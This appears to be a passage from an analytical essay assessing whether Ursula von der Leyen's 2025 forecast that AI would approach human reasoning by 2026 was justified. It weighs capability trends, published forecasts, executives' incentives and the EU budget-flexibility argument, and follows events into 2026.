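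METR's measurements suggested that AI was also getting better at longer work. In March 2025 METR reported that the leading model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes. This task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. The model had come out in February, 22 months before the end of 2026, so extending the slower trend gives

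$$50 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{22/7} \approx 7 \text{ hours},$$

and the faster one gives about 38 hours. Someone who trusted these trends in May 2025 could have expected AI to manage a day's or a week's programming by the end of 2026, though with a 50 percent failure rate. That would be a reasonable basis for saying that AI might approach human ability at software. It says much less about other kinds of reasoning.

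The contrary evidence was just as recent. In March 2025 researchers gave leading reasoning models the six problems of that year's US mathematical olympiad, which require full proofs. Google's new Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 percent, and the other models all scored below 5 percent. On a harder version of ARC-AGI released the same month, o3 scored below 5 percent, though at least two people had solved each puzzle. Both results suggested that the models had learned to do well on familiar kinds of test and struggled when the task changed.

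*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND Europe, describes a "jagged frontier": models do well where there is plenty of clean data, as in coding and formal mathematics, but often fail at common sense and messy problems. Some of the report's examples postdate the speech, but others, such as models' mistakes on logical trick questions, had been public since 2024.

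The most useful source was the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired. Its panel included experts nominated by 30 governments and by the EU, as Negele and colleagues note. The report described o3's results as a striking advance and concluded that progress over the following months and years could range from slow to extremely rapid. A speechwriter who relied on it could have written that AI might approach human reasoning within a few years, and that experts disagreed.

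### What informed people expected

Negele and colleagues also review forecasts published by 2025. The table lists some of them alongside the October 2023 survey of researchers and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from the month before the speech.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast for AGI or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Users of the site Metaculus | Late 2024 | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2031 |
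| Heads of leading AI companies | 2024–2025 | Within about 2 to 5 years |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 50% by 2028 |

None of these forecasters thought AGI more likely than not by the end of 2026. Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* many readers considered wildly fast, had a median date two years later than von der Leyen's. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

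All these forecasts concern a harder event than the one she predicted. The Metaculus question, for instance, required general robotics. An informed person who gave AGI a 10 to 25 percent chance by 2027 might reasonably have given the middle reading of "approach human reasoning" 30 or 40 percent. "We expect" was therefore too confident by roughly 10 to 20 points, on the assumptions most favorable to her. If she meant AGI, the gap was at least 25 points, and no change in survey wording would explain it.

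### Three executives and a scientist

Executives of AI companies have some value as sources because they see models months before the public does. Benjamin Todd, whose review of forecasts Negele and colleagues summarise, found that these executives had been comparatively accurate about earlier jumps in capability, but he judged their forecast dates optimistic, perhaps by several years.

The trouble is that they had reasons to give early dates whatever they believed. All of them needed investors or customers who expected AI to keep improving quickly. Suppose an executive has a 90 percent chance of announcing that human-level reasoning is close if it really is, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. The announcement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which should move someone from 10 percent to 14. Even if three such announcements were fully independent, they would give

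$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 1.5^3 = 0.375,$$

or a probability of about 27 percent. They weren't independent, since the executives followed the same research and partly relied on one another's products, so counting all three in full would be double counting. On these figures, even a credulous reading of three executives doesn't justify "we expect".

Their public statements were also less definite than hers. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Huang predicted in March 2024 that AI would pass human tests within five years, or by 2029. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, but he gave no year. Bengio estimated in 2023 that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. Together, these statements gave a wide range of dates with 2026 near the earliest, but von der Leyen presented 2026 as the expected date.

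Bengio's inclusion among her sources weakens the charge that she heard only from people with something to sell. He had no AI product to promote, though his worry about AI's dangers may have inclined him to take early dates seriously. The charge that she exaggerated what her sources believed is harder to answer.

The signatories complained that the executives offered marketing instead of "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast. They were right to ask the Commission for independent advice. A financial interest is a reason to give a claim less weight and look for other evidence. By May 2025, a fair search would have found some evidence supporting the executives' claims.

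The Commission's sourcing was poor elsewhere too. Science|Business, a research policy news service, reported that Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, appeared to have cited a discredited study when she said in a speech that AI boosts patents. The magazine article that the Commission gave as a reference didn't mention AI's effect on patents. This makes carelessness with sources a more likely explanation for von der Leyen's speech than deliberate repetition of one company's message, though it doesn't prove it.

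### From 2050 to next year

A jump from 2050 to 2026 sounds enormous, and some of it was justified. To see how much, take someone who in September 2020 held Cotra's view, with a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036. If the 15 percent is spread evenly, and nothing had happened by 20 May 2025, the chance of arrival by the end of 2026 was only about 1.6 percent. To expect it, the person would have to reach at least 50 percent, which implies a likelihood ratio of

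$$\frac{0.50/0.50}{0.016/0.984} \approx 60.$$

Metaculus users also made a large update. In 2020 their median for AGI was about 50 years away, and by late 2024 they gave it a 25 percent chance by 2027. That implies a chance of about 17 to 25 percent by the end of 2026, depending on whether "by 2027" includes that year. Moving from 1.6 percent to that range requires multiplying the odds by roughly 13 to 20, and reaching an even chance requires multiplying them by a further 3 to 5.

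An official who had expected AGI around 2050 was therefore right to revise that forecast sharply. GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the reasoning models were all public by May 2025, and they were far more likely if AGI was near than if it was decades away. If the Commission had still been planning around 2050, it would have been fair to call it late. Von der Leyen updated in the right direction, but she overshot if by "approach human reasoning" she meant anything like what the older forecasters had in mind. On the middle reading she overshot by less, but nobody can calculate by how much because no one in 2020 was forecasting that event.

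### The argument for a flexible budget

Von der Leyen was arguing that the EU, which fixes its budget for seven years at a time, should leave itself more freedom to move money. She was not asking for money to prepare for AGI. About 90 percent of the current budget was committed from the start, and less than 4 percent was designed to be flexible. AI was one example alongside floods and heatwaves, and she had already spoken of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, so her case would have been almost as strong without AI.

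Confidence about AI would have weakened the case for keeping the choice open. Suppose a euro spent on AI is worth €2 if AI advances quickly and €0.50 if it doesn't, while a euro spent on something else is worth €1 either way. A government that must choose now picks whichever is better on average. A government that can wait until it knows how quickly AI is advancing gets €2 if progress is fast and €1 if it isn't.

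| Chance that AI advances quickly | Best fixed choice | Value if the choice can wait | Gain from flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1.00 | €1.10 | €0.10 |
| 33% | €1.00 | €1.33 | €0.33 |
| 90% | €1.85 | €1.90 | €0.05 |

Flexibility is worth more the less certain a government is about the future. If von der Leyen had known what AI would do next year, she should have argued for committing money to it at once. Her proposal was much better supported by her next sentence, which said it was "simply impossible" to know how far innovation would have gone by the end of the next budget. The failure of older forecasts is a good reason to expect new ones to fail too.

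In July 2025, the Commission followed the speech with a proposal to cut the number of spending programmes from 52 to 16 and leave part of the money unallocated (Euronews, 2025). Von der Leyen again justified the change by citing the difficulty of reacting to one crisis after another. A government could support that plan whether it expected AGI in 2026, in 2050 or never.

Some Europeans think the budget should commit more to AI in advance. In The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (October 2026), entrepreneurs and scientists warned that "what is not secured in this budget will not exist before 2035". They had a point about projects that take many years, because an investor in a data centre wants to know that public money will still be there. But they assumed that the next budget would be as rigid as the last, and von der Leyen had proposed to make it more flexible.

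Her critics have a stronger case about the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in April 2025. In it, officials expected the next generation of leading models to bring a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities", and they planned very large computing centres called gigafactories. Shrishak and Birhane see this as speculation turned into policy, and they point to the electricity and water that data centres consume. Here a forecast could lead directly to a bad decision, because chips lose much of their value within a few years and a government that builds too early can't simply wait for demand.

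Even so, the budget speech can't have caused this spending, because in February von der Leyen had already announced €50 billion towards a €200 billion AI investment drive. Europe also needs computing power for ordinary uses of AI in hospitals and factories, so the gigafactories could be worth building even without AGI. Before blaming the plan on hype, a reviewer would need the Commission's estimates of demand for computing power, with and without rapid AI progress.

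### The same sentence in August 2025 and November 2026

The statement's reputation has changed twice since May 2025. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many commentators, and some said AI progress had stalled. When the scientists published their letter in November, newspapers were running many warnings about an AI bubble, and a forecast of human-like reasoning by 2026 looked foolish.

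The disappointment with GPT-5 was poor evidence even at the time. Negele and colleagues point out that the model scored in line with the existing trend on several widely used tests. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but people noticed it less because OpenAI had released many models in between. A month before GPT-5, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, only four months after leading models had failed badly at the American one.

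By late 2026 the forecast looked prescient. That November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI. AI's record on proofs, one of the best arguments against von der Leyen in spring 2025, had become the best argument for her.

She knew about neither event when she spoke in May 2025, so judging her speech more harshly because of GPT-5 or more favourably because of the Riemann hypothesis would be outcome bias. It is also unclear how much the proofs vindicate her, since a system can prove a great theorem and still lack abilities that nearly every adult has. She was arguably right on the middle reading and wrong on the strict one.

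The proofs are some evidence about her sources. The executives had predicted very fast progress, and progress was very fast, so in 2026 officials should give their next forecasts somewhat more weight. This later evidence can't justify relying on them in 2025.

### How excessive was it?

Scientists were right to object that the Commission had repeated forecasts from companies it regulates without attributing them. Companies can use a forecast endorsed by the Commission president to attract investors, and her staff may hesitate to question it. The Commission could have consulted its scientific advisers or quoted the international panel to which the EU had nominated an expert. It took about three months to explain a two-sentence claim, which suggests that nobody had a proper assessment ready.

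Von der Leyen's defenders can fairly answer that the scientists attacked a claim she hadn't made. She predicted that AI would approach human reasoning, not that it would equal or surpass it. By May 2025 AI was improving fast enough to make this a real possibility, and several serious forecasters expected it within a few years. The signatories offered no date or probability of their own. If the Commission had accepted their view that there was no evidence of rapid progress, it would have been badly prepared for 2026.

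The complaint of excess is therefore partly justified. Von der Leyen presented a respectable minority view as the Commission's expectation, without indicating how uncertain it was. The fault was moderate, about as serious as the American commission's in March 2021, when it described AGI as "decades away" without qualification. Her policy conclusion was sound and didn't depend on the claim. Saying "some expect", as she had in Paris, would have corrected most of the fault.

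An internal assessment from spring 2025 could change this verdict. If Commission staff had defined the event, reviewed the evidence for and against, and concluded that it had a 60 percent chance by the end of 2026, the forecast would still look high beside others from the time, but the Commission would not have been merely repeating hype. If the speechwriter had only seen headlines about three executives, the sourcing would be worse than it now appears.

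### The executives again in 2026

Von der Leyen relied on AI executives again in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, this time to argue for caution. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had told the Commission it was time to slow down on AI that improves itself, and if the people developing the technology thought so, "then we should be too". She proposed bringing the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces that phrase to an essay Amodei had published four days before the speech.

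An executive's call for a slowdown is better evidence of danger than a promise of rapid progress is of progress, because a slowdown could reduce the company's sales. But the call is still not fully reliable evidence, because a company that is ahead may gain if everyone slows down together, and Amodei also wanted an exemption from American competition law so that the laboratories could coordinate. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it the day before von der Leyen spoke, arguing that competition already gave companies reason to build AI safely.

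This time she said whose opinion she was relying on, so listeners could allow for the executives' interests. The Commission also planned to work further with other governments on model testing and early warning, according to its *State of the Union 2026* (2026). That work could give a future president a better source to cite than a chief executive's essay.
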